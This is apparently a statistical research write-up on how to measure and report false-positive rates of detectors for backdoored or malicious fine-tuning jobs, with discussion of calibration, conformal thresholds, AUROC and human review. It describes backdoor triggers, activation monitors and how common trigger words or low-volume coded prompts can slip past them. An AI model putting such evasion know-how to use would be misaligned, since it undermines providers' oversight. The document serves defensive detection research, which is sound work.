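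The clean fine-tunes do not need to share the suspect's task. In a test on six backdoors, the method named a trigger token for all six, whether the clean models had trained on the suspect's task or on an unrelated one. A provider could therefore reuse one collection of clean models for many customers. However, the test measured whether the method finds the right token in a backdoored model, not how often it flags a clean one.

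To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the model's highest z for any token with a threshold, which is the highest such value among clean models not used to compute μ and s. The threshold produced no false alarms when all models had the same training recipe. In a run with more varied recipes, it flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

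The subtraction in the first step is probably why gentler training raises a score. Suppose ordinary fine-tunes all move a certain weight by about 10 units. Subtracting one from another leaves almost nothing, so a difference near zero is normal among the clean pairs. A fine-tune at a quarter of the learning rate moves the weight by perhaps 2.5 units, which leaves a difference of 7.5 and looks highly unusual.

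To address this, Khilar rescales each model's weight changes to the median size among the clean models before subtracting. In the example, this multiplies the change of 2.5 by four, which removes the difference. With rescaling, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in the run. Six clean models are too few to prove that the problem is gone, and they include the two that revealed it, so rescaling still needs to be tested on new fine-tuning recipes.

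In a set of benign controls, varying the training recipe may matter as much as varying the data, at least for detectors that read weights. A study that trained on Alpaca, Dolly and a dozen other datasets, all at one learning rate, could still miss the condition that produced Khilar's false alarms.

### Calibrating by recipe

The most direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each recipe, and Lelle's rank results suggest this can work, but there can be many recipes. A service that offers three base models, four ranks, four learning rates and three training lengths has 144 combinations, so running 100 controls for each would take 14,400 fine-tunes. At $120 each, the average that Egler and colleagues spent, these would cost about $1.7 million, and the provider would have to repeat much of the work for every new base model.

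A provider can reduce the calibration needed by offering fewer settings or by calibrating only the popular ones. It could also wait until a job scores near the threshold and then train a harmless reference model with the same settings, much as Pallakonda and colleagues do. Only a small share of jobs would then need the extra training. Because the provider runs the training, it could also match the seed, which might remove some of the noise that Lelle found on the larger Qwen model, though nobody seems to have tested this.

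Sites that host other people's models are in a weaker position. They can read an adapter's rank from its files, but they may have to rely on the uploader's description for the rest of the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that this description could be wrong. Services that let customers write their own training code have no fixed list of recipes to calibrate for.

### Normalising the score

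Normalising takes much less work, because one correction can cover many recipes. Khilar's rescaling, for example, needs no new fine-tunes at the suspect's learning rate. But a correction can also remove the evidence that a detector relies on. Lelle's weight score uses only the sizes of changes, so rescaling every matrix to a standard size would make all the scores equal and the detector useless. Dividing by the average size over all matrices would keep the differences between matrices, but Lelle has not yet found a version of the score that doesn't depend on rank.

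Khilar also tried dividing the scores from each part of the network by the highest value a clean model produced there, because some parts give high scores even in clean models. Without this correction, the method identified a trigger token in all eight ordinary backdoored models; with it, only three. The parts with high clean scores were also the ones where the trigger showed up most strongly. The correction was also imprecise, because the highest value in the same part of the network differed by a factor of two to three between clean models.

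A tester who adds a correction therefore has to remeasure both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. It also helps to know how much clean models vary under a single recipe, because this variation limits how precise any correction can be. In Khilar's clean SmolLM2 models, the size of the weight changes stayed within about 5% of the median, but in clean Qwen models it ranged from 40% below to 27% above. A threshold developed on SmolLM2 alone would have seemed much more reliable than it was.

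### Holding out datasets and recipes

To tell whether either remedy worked, the tester needs fine-tunes unlike those used for calibration. A held-out dataset, which would have improved the adapter study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, shows only whether the threshold holds on new data. To check whether it also holds for a new training recipe, the tester can hold out a whole rank or learning rate. Lelle's threshold passed every test at rank 16 but failed completely at both held-out ranks.

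Holding out dataset and rank together is also useful, for example by calibrating on Alpaca and GSM8K at ranks 8 and 16 and testing on Dolly at rank 32. A customer's job will often differ from the controls in several ways, and two changes that would not push a score over the threshold separately could do so together. The worst false-positive rate among the held-out groups is more informative than the average. If a detector flags no benign fine-tunes at three ranks and all of them at a fourth, its average rate is 25%, although its rate at each rank is either 0% or 100%.

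The held-out fine-tunes must not influence the detector's design either. Tanveer built a scanner that gives one of three verdicts (clean, suspicious or backdoored) and revised its rules after seeing false alarms on clean models. The final version labelled all 17 clean models suspicious and none backdoored. Tanveer warns that these counts don't estimate the scanner's general accuracy, because the same models had influenced the rules.

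### Calibrating on a provider's real jobs

Held-out controls still reflect a researcher's guess about what customers do. A provider can avoid guessing by running the detector on past fine-tuning jobs and setting the threshold from the resulting scores.

A provider can estimate the FPR without knowing which past jobs were attacks, as long as attacks are rare. Suppose it scores 10,000 past jobs and sets the threshold to flag the highest 100. If ten of the 10,000 were attacks, then between 90 and 100 of the flagged jobs were harmless, and the FPR is between 0.9% and 1.0%. The estimate is less precise at very low rates. If the provider flags only the highest ten, those could all be attacks or all be harmless, so the FPR could be between zero and 0.1%. To narrow that range, someone would have to investigate the flagged jobs individually.

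The overall false-positive rate can be low even when the rate is high for one recipe or for unusual data. The provider should therefore calculate the rate separately for each common recipe, using the scores it already has.

Real jobs cannot replace controls entirely. A new base model has no past jobs on the day it launches, which is when the old threshold is least reliable. Past jobs also contain too few known attacks to measure the detection rate. It is probably best to normalise the score first, then set a provisional threshold with controls that cover the main recipes, and adjust it as real jobs come in.

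The detector studies described so far all used fine-tunes that researchers made or collected themselves, and none gives a provider's false-positive rate on real jobs. OpenAI's and Microsoft's public outlines of their checks don't give one either. Either company could publish the share of jobs it blocks for each base model, and the share it later clears on appeal, without revealing its thresholds or any customer's data.

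## How many benign fine-tunes a 1% false-positive claim needs

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1%, a tester needs at least 299 independent benign fine-tunes, and the detector must flag none of them. If it flags a few, the tester needs between 500 and 1,000. Most detector studies have used far fewer, and repeated audits of the same few models don't count as additional independent fine-tunes.

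### No false alarms

Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is p. It then passes a randomly chosen benign fine-tune with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this limit, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n controls would be less than 1 in 20. 3/n approximates the limit well when n is above about 30.

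Three published results show how much the limit depends on n. Lelle used four clean adapters to set the weight threshold for rank 16. Egler and colleagues reported no false alarms for the version of their auditing agent that reviews ten earlier audits, but they had only five benign fine-tunes. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used 50 benign test adapters for each base model.

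| Controls, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the FPR | Where this number occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | Lelle |
| 5 | 45.1% | Egler and colleagues |
| 50 | 5.8% | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues |
| 299 | just under 1% | none of the three |

A detector that wrongly blocks nearly half of honest customers could therefore make no mistakes on five controls, so that result can't rule out such a high rate, even if it is unlikely.

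These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher. The detector flagged none of the 16 models that Bulut trained to follow a harmless hidden rule, which gives a one-sided limit of 17% and a two-sided limit of 21%.

### A few false alarms

When the detector flags some of the benign fine-tunes, the usual exact method for estimating the range of its false-positive rate is the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper end is the false-positive rate at which the detector would have a 2.5% chance of flagging that many or fewer. The lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of flagging that many or more.

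One false alarm in 100 independent controls gives an interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the true rate could be more than five times the reported 1%. Bulut's 7 false alarms in 320 plain clean models give an interval from about 0.9% to 4.5%. Each of those models had its own random seed and training data, so it's reasonable to treat them as independent examples of one kind of job. The result supports a claim of "below 5%" but not "below 1%".

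A common shortcut is to take the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The shortcut is especially bad when errors are rare. One false alarm in 100 gives an interval from −1.0% to 3.0%, and none in 50 gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the false-positive rate is known to be exactly zero. Even 7 in 320 gives 0.6% to 3.8%, which is too low at both ends.

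A tester who wants to allow for some false alarms needs more benign fine-tunes. The table gives the number needed for a one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate below 1%, and the probability that a detector with a given true false-positive rate would pass.

| Controls | Most false alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true FPR is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
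| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 76% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 87% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | 98% |

So 299 is a minimum rather than a sensible target. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% would fail the 299-control test almost four times out of five, even though its rate is below 1%. The test works best for detectors whose true rate is far below the claimed rate.

The tester also has to choose the number of controls in advance. Suppose a tester plans for 299, sees one false alarm, extends the test to 473, sees another and extends it again. Each extension gives the detector another chance to pass, so the total risk of wrongly passing it rises above 5%.

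### Repeated audits of the same fine-tune

All of these calculations assume independent controls. The 100 benign audits by Egler and colleagues were not independent, because they covered only five models. An agent that misreads the protein data in one audit is likely to misread it in others, because it is given the same training file and model each time.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. If each group has m members, the design effect is

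design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the effective number of independent results. Here a group is one fine-tune and its members are the audits. If every fine-tune has the same chance of a false alarm in each audit, ρ is 0. If the detector either always flags a given fine-tune or never does, ρ is 1.

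For five models with 20 audits each:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 |

Repeating audits on the same models soon adds little. With ρ at 0.5, going from 20 to 100 audits per model raises the effective number only from 9.5 to 9.9, and more audits can't raise it above 10. Auditing 100 different models once each would give an effective number of 100.

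The published result doesn't show which row applies, because one false alarm is too few to show whether false alarms cluster in particular models. The formula is also only a rough guide here, since it describes the variance of an average rather than the probability of a rare event.

A tester who ignores the grouping can underestimate the false-positive rate. As an extreme example, suppose the detector always flags one kind of honest job, which makes up 5% of all honest jobs, and never flags the rest. The true false-positive rate is then 5%. There is a 77% chance that five randomly chosen controls would include none of that kind, in which case all 100 audits of them would be clean. A tester who treated those audits as 100 independent controls would calculate an upper limit of 3%, which is below the true rate. With 100 different fine-tunes, the chance of seeing no false alarms would have been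 0.6%.

A claim about how often the detector flags honest customers depends mainly on the number of benign fine-tunes, because testing more of them measures how much honest customers vary. Auditing the same model repeatedly measures how much the detector's verdict varies from run to run, which matters if a provider plans to audit each job only once.

Grouping can also occur without repeated audits. The 50 test adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are different models, but 13 were trained on Alpaca, 13 on Dolly, 12 on GSM8K and 12 on SQuAD-v2. If results for adapters trained on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about seven. All 50 count towards a claim about new adapters trained on those four datasets, but for a claim about datasets in general the effective sample size could be as low as four, which would raise the upper limit from 5.8% to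 52.7%. Tests of language models have the same problem when their questions come in related groups, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) draws on work in economics about when to adjust for it.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

This section has so far assumed that the threshold was fixed before the test. Testers often use the benign controls to choose it, and a natural choice is just above the highest benign score. The detector then flags none of the controls, but only because the threshold was set above all their scores.

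The controls can still limit the expected false-positive rate on new jobs if the benign scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Among n controls and one new benign job, each score is then equally likely to be the highest, so the new job scores above all the controls with probability 1/(n + 1), or less if there are ties. If the detector flags only jobs that score above all the controls, its expected false-positive rate is at most 1% with 99 controls and at most 20% with the four clean adapters that Lelle used.

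This is an average over all the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. A provider has only one set, and its controls may all happen to score low. With 99 controls, the true rate exceeds 1% about 37% of the time and exceeds 3% about 5% of the time. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the tester again needs 299 controls, because the probability that none of n controls scores in the top 1% of benign jobs is 0.99ⁿ.

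Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the general formula. Neyman–Pearson classification sets a cap on one kind of error and then makes the other kind as rare as possible, which is what a provider wants when it decides how many false alarms it can tolerate. If α is the cap and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it, the smallest number of controls is

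n = log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up

At a 5% risk, this gives 59 controls for a 5% cap and 299 for a 1% cap. More controls allow a lower threshold. With 473, the tester can set the threshold at the second-highest benign score and still be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is below 1%. With 628, the tester can use the third-highest. A lower threshold catches more attacks, so extra controls can improve the detection rate as well as the evidence for the false-positive rate.

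Tong and colleagues also simulated a tester picking the lowest threshold at which the observed false-positive rate is within the cap. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points from the class on which false positives are measured, and set the cap at 5%. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over five portions of the data, did no better. Their method kept the true rate below the cap at least 95% of the time, as designed.

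One of the guarantee's two conditions is that the controls used to set the threshold were not also used to train the detector, because a trained detector usually gives lower scores to benign examples it has already seen. The adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues meets this condition with a separate validation set that includes about 80 benign adapters. When the benign and poisoned scores in that set don't overlap, the threshold is above all 80 benign scores, so the expected false-positive rate on similar new adapters is at most 1.2% and the 95% limit is 3.7%.

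The second condition is exchangeability, which a change of training recipe can break. All of Lelle's clean rank-32 adapters scored above the threshold set on rank-16 adapters, and adding more rank-16 controls would not have prevented this.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, approach the same problem from the side of the individual job. They give each new case a p-value, which for a fine-tuning detector would be

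p-value = (1 + number of benign controls that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 controls score at least as high as a customer's job, the job's p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. Flagging every job with a p-value of 0.01 or less keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% on average. The smallest possible p-value with 99 controls is 1/100, so a provider with that many can't use this method to aim for a rate of 0.5%.

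Bates and colleagues stress that an average guarantee may be too weak for someone who has to rely on a single set of controls. The true false-positive rate varies from set to set around the target rate α, with a relative spread of roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of controls and nα is the number of benign controls expected above the threshold. With 1,600 controls and a 1% target, nα is only 16 and the spread is about 25%, and they consider it quite possible for the true rate to exceed 1.5%. At the same target, a tester would need 10,000 controls to reduce the spread to 10%.

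They also offer a stronger guarantee that holds at every threshold at once, so the tester may look at the scores before choosing one. This guarantee requires larger p-values. With 1,000 controls and 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.1% to about 0.46%. By the same formula, a tester who wants this guarantee and 95% confidence in a rate below 1% needs about 600 controls, twice as many as for a rule fixed in advance.

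### Calibrating on prompts

A detector that classifies prompts instead of whole fine-tunes can collect benign cases much faster. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes one that monitors a fine-tuned model in use. The detector compares the model's weights with the base model's and extracts the main directions of change, 40 per layer. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest similarity to the model's activations on the prompts so far. It flags a prompt if the similarity for any direction falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it.

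The false-positive rate of this rule falls as benign prompts accumulate. After n − 1 benign prompts, a new one has a 1/n chance of being the lowest so far in a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n.

The more directions the method monitors, the more prompts it needs to bring this bound below 1%. The method skips the last three layers, so a model with 32 layers has 1,160 directions, and the bound drops below 1% only after 232,000 prompts. The measured rate was much lower than the bound, probably because a strange prompt tends to fall outside several ranges at once and the bound counts each of them separately. After calibration on about 45,000 conversations, the average false-positive rate on held-out conversations was between 0.2% and 0.7% in nine backdoor experiments.

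The wider ranges can also make the detector miss attacks. In one experiment, the detector flagged only 27% of prompts containing a trigger before the model began its answer. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect it missed the rest because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the experiment with rarer trigger words, the detector flagged 53%.

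This approach suits a provider willing to monitor each customer's model separately, since ordinary traffic supplies the benign cases. It doesn't replace benign fine-tunes in a test of detectors that judge whole models. All 45,000 conversations went to one fine-tuned model at a time, so they show how often the detector interrupts that model's users but provide little evidence of how the rate would differ on the next customer's model.

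### One audit out of a hundred

A detection rate can depend heavily on a single benign score, as the main result of Egler and colleagues shows. Their detection rate was 56.2% with one false alarm, but only 6.2% at the lowest threshold with none. The paper doesn't give the threshold for the 6.2% rate, but it was presumably 10, because the main result used 9 and the scores are whole numbers up to 10.

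One more benign audit with a score of 9 can therefore reduce the detection rate reported at a 1% false-positive rate from more than half of the attacks to one in 16. If the only benign audit that scored 9 had scored 8 instead, the headline result could have been 56.2% detection with no false alarms. If a second benign audit had scored 9, the false-positive rate at that threshold would have been 2%, and the detection rate at 1% would have been much lower.

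The results for other sets of tools show the same instability. All four sets below let the agent read the training file and query the models:

| Further tools | Detection at 0% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Summary of the training file | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Altered benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
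| Altered benchmark, summary and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Adding Python seems to raise detection at a 1% FPR from 4.2% to 56.2%, but the AUROC doesn't change, and detection at a 5% FPR hardly does. The ability to run code is unlikely to make such a difference at one point on the curve and almost none elsewhere. Slightly lower scores on a few benign audits would be enough to explain the jump. The best set of tools also depends on the FPR. The full set has the highest detection rate at 1%, but at 0% its rate is far below that of the altered benchmark alone.

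The threshold of 9 came from the same audits that gave the 1% false-positive rate, and the headline result is for the set of tools, out of nine, that did best at that rate. Both choices tend to make a result look better than it would on new fine-tunes. However, an 11-point scale leaves little room for picking a lucky threshold, and the "critical" band in the agent's instructions begins at 9, so a tester might well have chosen it in advance. Bulut fixed the threshold, the prompt and the criteria for success before making the test models, so the 2.2% rate in that study is a fairer estimate.

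A coarse scale also works poorly with the rule that sets the threshold above the highest benign score. For the full set of tools, this rule gives a threshold of 10 and a detection rate of 6.2%. If one of 299 controls scored 10, the threshold would be above the top of the scale and the detector could never raise an alarm. Averaging several audits of each model would give a finer scale and reduce the effect of a single odd score, but the tester would have to average the same number of audits for every customer's job.

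### What 299 controls cost

Egler and colleagues spent an average of $120 per fine-tune. At that price, 299 controls would cost about $36,000, compared with about $600 for their five. The test that allows five false alarms needs 1,049 controls, which would cost about $126,000. Many academic groups couldn't afford either sum, but both are small for a company that sells fine-tuning. The actual cost would depend on the size of the jobs. Using tiny training files would save money, but the tester would learn less about customers with large ones.

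Since a basic audit costs about $1, repeating it can be worthwhile despite the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, the cheapest plan is about 11 audits per fine-tune. About 163 fine-tunes, at a total cost of about $21,000, would then give the same effective sample size as 299 fine-tunes audited once each. The saving depends on ρ, which the tester doesn't know in advance. If ρ turned out to be 1, the effective sample size would be only 163, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate with no false alarms would be 1.8%.

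A control for a detector that reads only the training file requires no training. Egler and colleagues' agent had an AUROC of 0.849 when given only the file, higher than with all its tools, and detected 23.1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. A tester could measure this version's false-positive rate on several hundred public datasets for a few hundred dollars. It seems odd that nobody has done this, since it would also show which kinds of harmless data the agent wrongly flags.

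### Small models as stand-ins

Detectors that examine the finished model need benign fine-tunes, and running hundreds of them is practical with a small model like Bulut's. Whether fine-tunes of a small model can stand in for those of a large one depends on what the detector measures.

The case for small stand-in models is weakest for detectors that read weights. Lelle's weight score stopped working on the larger Qwen model, so hundreds more controls on the smaller one would have made the threshold more precise only for the smaller model. Stand-ins are more promising for scores based on behaviour, because Lelle's behavioural threshold did carry over to new base models, but with only one clean adapter tested per model.

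Bulut repeated the main experiment on a model with 1 billion weights, using the same code and prompt. The detector flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. This is encouraging, but with only 27 clean models, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 10.5%. A result of 0 in 27 would occur about 55% of the time if the rate had stayed at 2.2% and about 11% of the time if it had risen to 8%, so the experiment can't distinguish well between the two rates.

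Controls made from small models could also understate the false-positive rate for large ones. An auditing agent that looks for harmful answers might give a small model a low score because its answers are too incoherent to be dangerous, while a large model trained on the same data would get a high score.

Small-model controls are more useful for planning a test than for supporting its final claim. A tester can train several hundred of them to find which datasets and recipes cause false alarms and to estimate ρ roughly. The tester can then fix the threshold and train fewer full-size controls, with realistic proportions of the kinds that caused false alarms. Fifty-nine full-size controls with no false alarms would cost about $7,000 and support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 5%.

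## How to report a detector at a low false-positive rate

A detector can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the low false-positive rates that providers need, as in the toy data at the start. A report therefore has to give the detection rate at a low false-positive rate, with enough detail for readers to judge it.

### Why AUROC misleads

In the tool comparison by Egler and colleagues, adding Python to complete the full set of tools raised the published detection rate at a 1% FPR from 4.2% to 56.2% but left the AUROC at 0.811. Another set had the best AUROC, so a provider with a 1% FPR limit that chose by AUROC would not have chosen the full set.

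The ranking of two sets of tools can also change from one low false-positive rate to another. The agent had an AUROC of 0.849 both when it could only read the training file and when it could also query the models and run the plain benchmark. At a 0% FPR, it caught 18.1% of attacks from the file alone and 1.9% with the extra tools. At a 1% FPR, it caught 23.1% from the file alone and 35.6% with the extra tools.

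AUROC is the average detection rate over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so the range from 0 to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. A detector that catches nothing at FPRs below 1% and everything at FPRs of 1% or more has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 1.00 for a perfect detector, but it is useless to a provider that needs an FPR below 1%.

### The precedent in privacy research

Egler and colleagues call the detection rate at a low FPR the most critical measure for their problem. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, had helped make the same case in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which studied attacks that guess whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly judged these attacks by accuracy or AUROC.

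Carlini and colleagues used two hypothetical attacks to argue against judging attacks by accuracy. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy, because it is certain about a few users.

They found the same problem in a real attack, which relies on models making smaller errors on examples they have trained on. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, it identified no training examples. They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, along with the full curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low end easier to see. They noted that designing for low FPRs was already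 typical in many areas of computer security.

*LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a new membership inference attack, calls the focus on low FPRs a convention. It also reports a partial AUC, which is the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve.

Fine-tuning research can use the same measure, but matching the precision is harder. In their running example, Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 examples from outside the training data, so an FPR of 0.1% meant 25 false positives. With 100 benign audits, an FPR of 1% means one false positive. A partial AUC up to an FPR of 1% would then depend on one or two benign scores, so the raw counts would be more informative.

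### Operating points that no threshold gives

The agent's 11-point scale allows only 11 thresholds, and a threshold of 0 flags everything. With 160 adversarial audits, every real detection rate is a multiple of 1/160, or 0.625%.

The headline rate of 56.2% corresponds to 90 out of 160 audits, but four of the nine detection rates that Egler and colleagues give at a 1% FPR (1.4%, 4.2%, 20.3% and 47.7%) don't correspond to any whole number of audits. Judging from the arithmetic, the most likely explanation is interpolation. Software often joins the real operating points with straight lines, which gives a detection rate at exactly 1% FPR even if no threshold has that FPR.

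The 4.2% entry shows why interpolation matters. Without Python, the agent caught nothing at an FPR of zero. Suppose the highest threshold that flagged anything flagged 3 of the 100 benign audits and 20 of the 160 adversarial ones, a detection rate of 12.5%. A straight line from zero to that point passes through 4.2% at an FPR of 1%. But a provider with a 1% limit could not use that threshold, so its actual detection rate would be zero.

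The 20.3% detection rate for the agent with only the training file and model queries may also come from interpolation. The agent caught 9 of 160 attacks with no false alarms. If the next threshold caught 56 with two false alarms, a straight line between the two points would give 20.3% at a 1% false-positive rate. The best detection rate available at any real threshold within the 1% limit would then be 5.6%.

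The set with the best AUROC caught 45.3% at an FPR of zero. That figure isn't a multiple of 1/160 either, and interpolation can't explain it, because a real threshold must have produced that point. One audit may be missing from the count, since 72 out of 159 gives 45.3%.

A provider could achieve an interpolated rate by choosing at random between two thresholds for each job, but few customers would accept a decision made that way. Studies should therefore report only operating points that a single threshold can achieve. For a 1% limit, they should report the threshold with the highest detection rate among those with an observed FPR of 1% or less, along with its observed FPR. On an 11-point scale, researchers could publish how many benign and how many adversarial audits received each score. Readers could then calculate every operating point from those 22 numbers.

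### Prompts, audits, jobs and customers

A false-positive rate of 1% can describe very different detectors, depending on what the tester counted. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and its errors on different prompts are independent. A harmless model's chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly with use:

| Harmless prompts per day | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
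|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

This may be tolerable if the monitor only withholds one answer at a time, but if the provider suspends a model after any alarm, nearly every busy customer will lose service on the first day. To keep the chance of suspension at 1% over 10,000 prompts, the false-positive rate per prompt would have to be about one in a million.

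The CIFR benchmark measures the false-positive rate per prompt, as do Zhong and Raghunathan, who report a rate below 1.2% for their monitor. At just under 1.2%, a model that receives 1,000 harmless prompts a day would have nearly 12 false alarms a day. Errors probably cluster on certain kinds of prompt, so some customers would see many more than that and others almost none.

A provider can wait for several alarms before it acts. If it suspended a model only when more than 15 of the day's 500 prompts triggered alarms, the harmless model in the table would be suspended on fewer than one day in 10,000. But an attacker who sent ten coded prompts a day among ordinary ones would probably avoid suspension too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting policies for computer networks, where few users are hackers and acting on every signal is expensive.

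The 1% false-positive rate that Egler and colleagues report is per audit, which is also the rate per job if the provider audits each job once. Suppose the provider audits each job three times and the errors are independent. Blocking a job after any high score would give a rate per job of about 3%, and requiring two high scores would give about 0.03%. Neither rule changes the rate when the error comes from the job itself, for example if the agent misreads a protein dataset every time.

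Customers often run many jobs, and at a false-positive rate of 1% per job, a customer with 50 jobs a year has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. If each customer's jobs use similar data, the errors probably aren't independent, and most customers would never see a false alarm while a few would have every job blocked. The rate per job can be the same in both cases, so a provider should also count how many customers it has wrongly blocked.

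### How many alarms are right

The toy detector's false alarms far outnumbered its catches because so few jobs were attacks. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of jobs that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With the same 10,000 jobs, ten of them adversarial, a detector with the headline detection rate of 56.2% catches between five and six attacks.

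| FPR | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 36% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 85% |

The 5% row is a realistic possibility, because one false alarm in 100 audits of five models can't rule out a true rate of 5%. The two lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. In the tests, the detection rate fell to 6.2% at a threshold that produced no false alarms. If that threshold had a true FPR of 0.1%, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, hardly more than before.

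*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be right. Lowering the detection rate matters much less. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, going from 100% detection to 70% reduces the share of correct alarms from 66% to 58%.

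The problem is common enough that *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists it among ten pitfalls. In the paper's survey of people who had published security papers, 77% of respondents agreed that it occurs frequently in their field. The paper recommends reporting precision, while Carlini and colleagues prefer the true- and false-positive rates because these don't depend on the base rate, which is often unknown.

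For fine-tuning detectors, precision measured on the test set would be badly misleading. The headline result of Egler and colleagues has a precision of 99% on their test set, compared with 5.3% in the table, because more than 60% of their audits were of attacks. *Dos and Don'ts* warns that precision misleads when a test set contains too many attacks. Studies should report the true-positive and false-positive rates and add the precision at a few stated base rates, so that a provider can use the figure for the base rate closest to its own.

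### Human review

When only one alarm in 20 is right, a provider shouldn't ban customers automatically, but it can use the detector to choose which jobs a person reviews. A 1% FPR would lead to about 106 reviews for every 10,000 jobs, which a large company could manage.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's networks, judged real alarms. They were right in 83% of cases, although correct explanations were much rarer. Suppose reviewers of fine-tuning jobs were equally accurate on attacks and on harmless jobs:

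| Per 10,000 jobs | Attacks | Harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 10 | 9,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 5.6 | 100 |
| Blocked after review | 4.7 | 17 |

Review would cut the number of blocked honest customers from 100 to 17, but it would also lower the detection rate from 56% to 47%. Most of the blocked jobs would still be harmless. The weak explanations would also be a problem, because customers will want to know why they were blocked.

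Real reviewers' accuracy could be higher or lower than 83%. They can read the agent's evidence and ask the customer what the model is for, but they may not be able to read coded data. They may also stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but concluded from research on power stations and other industrial plants that most operators stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms are false, and in the example above 95% of alarms are false.

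*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* suggests using two thresholds, where the provider automatically rejects jobs that score above the higher one and runs further checks on jobs that score between the two. A provider with this design needs to report two false-positive rates, one for honest jobs it rejects automatically and one for those it delays. It also needs to report the final share of honest jobs it blocks after all checks.

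### Zero false positives in CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports "zero false positives on benign fine-tuning" in its abstract without giving the number of benign fine-tunes, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true false-positive rate.

CANARY runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and records how the activations in a middle layer differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into separate features, filters out features that mainly reflect writing style. The score is the squared size of the remaining difference, averaged over the prompts. Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless training data and tested the method on models with 0.5 to 2 billion weights.

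In the full paper, Parekh writes that the main experiment used "multiple seeds" but doesn't say how many. The threshold is two standard deviations above the average clean score, and Parekh describes the resulting FPR as below 2.5% "by construction".

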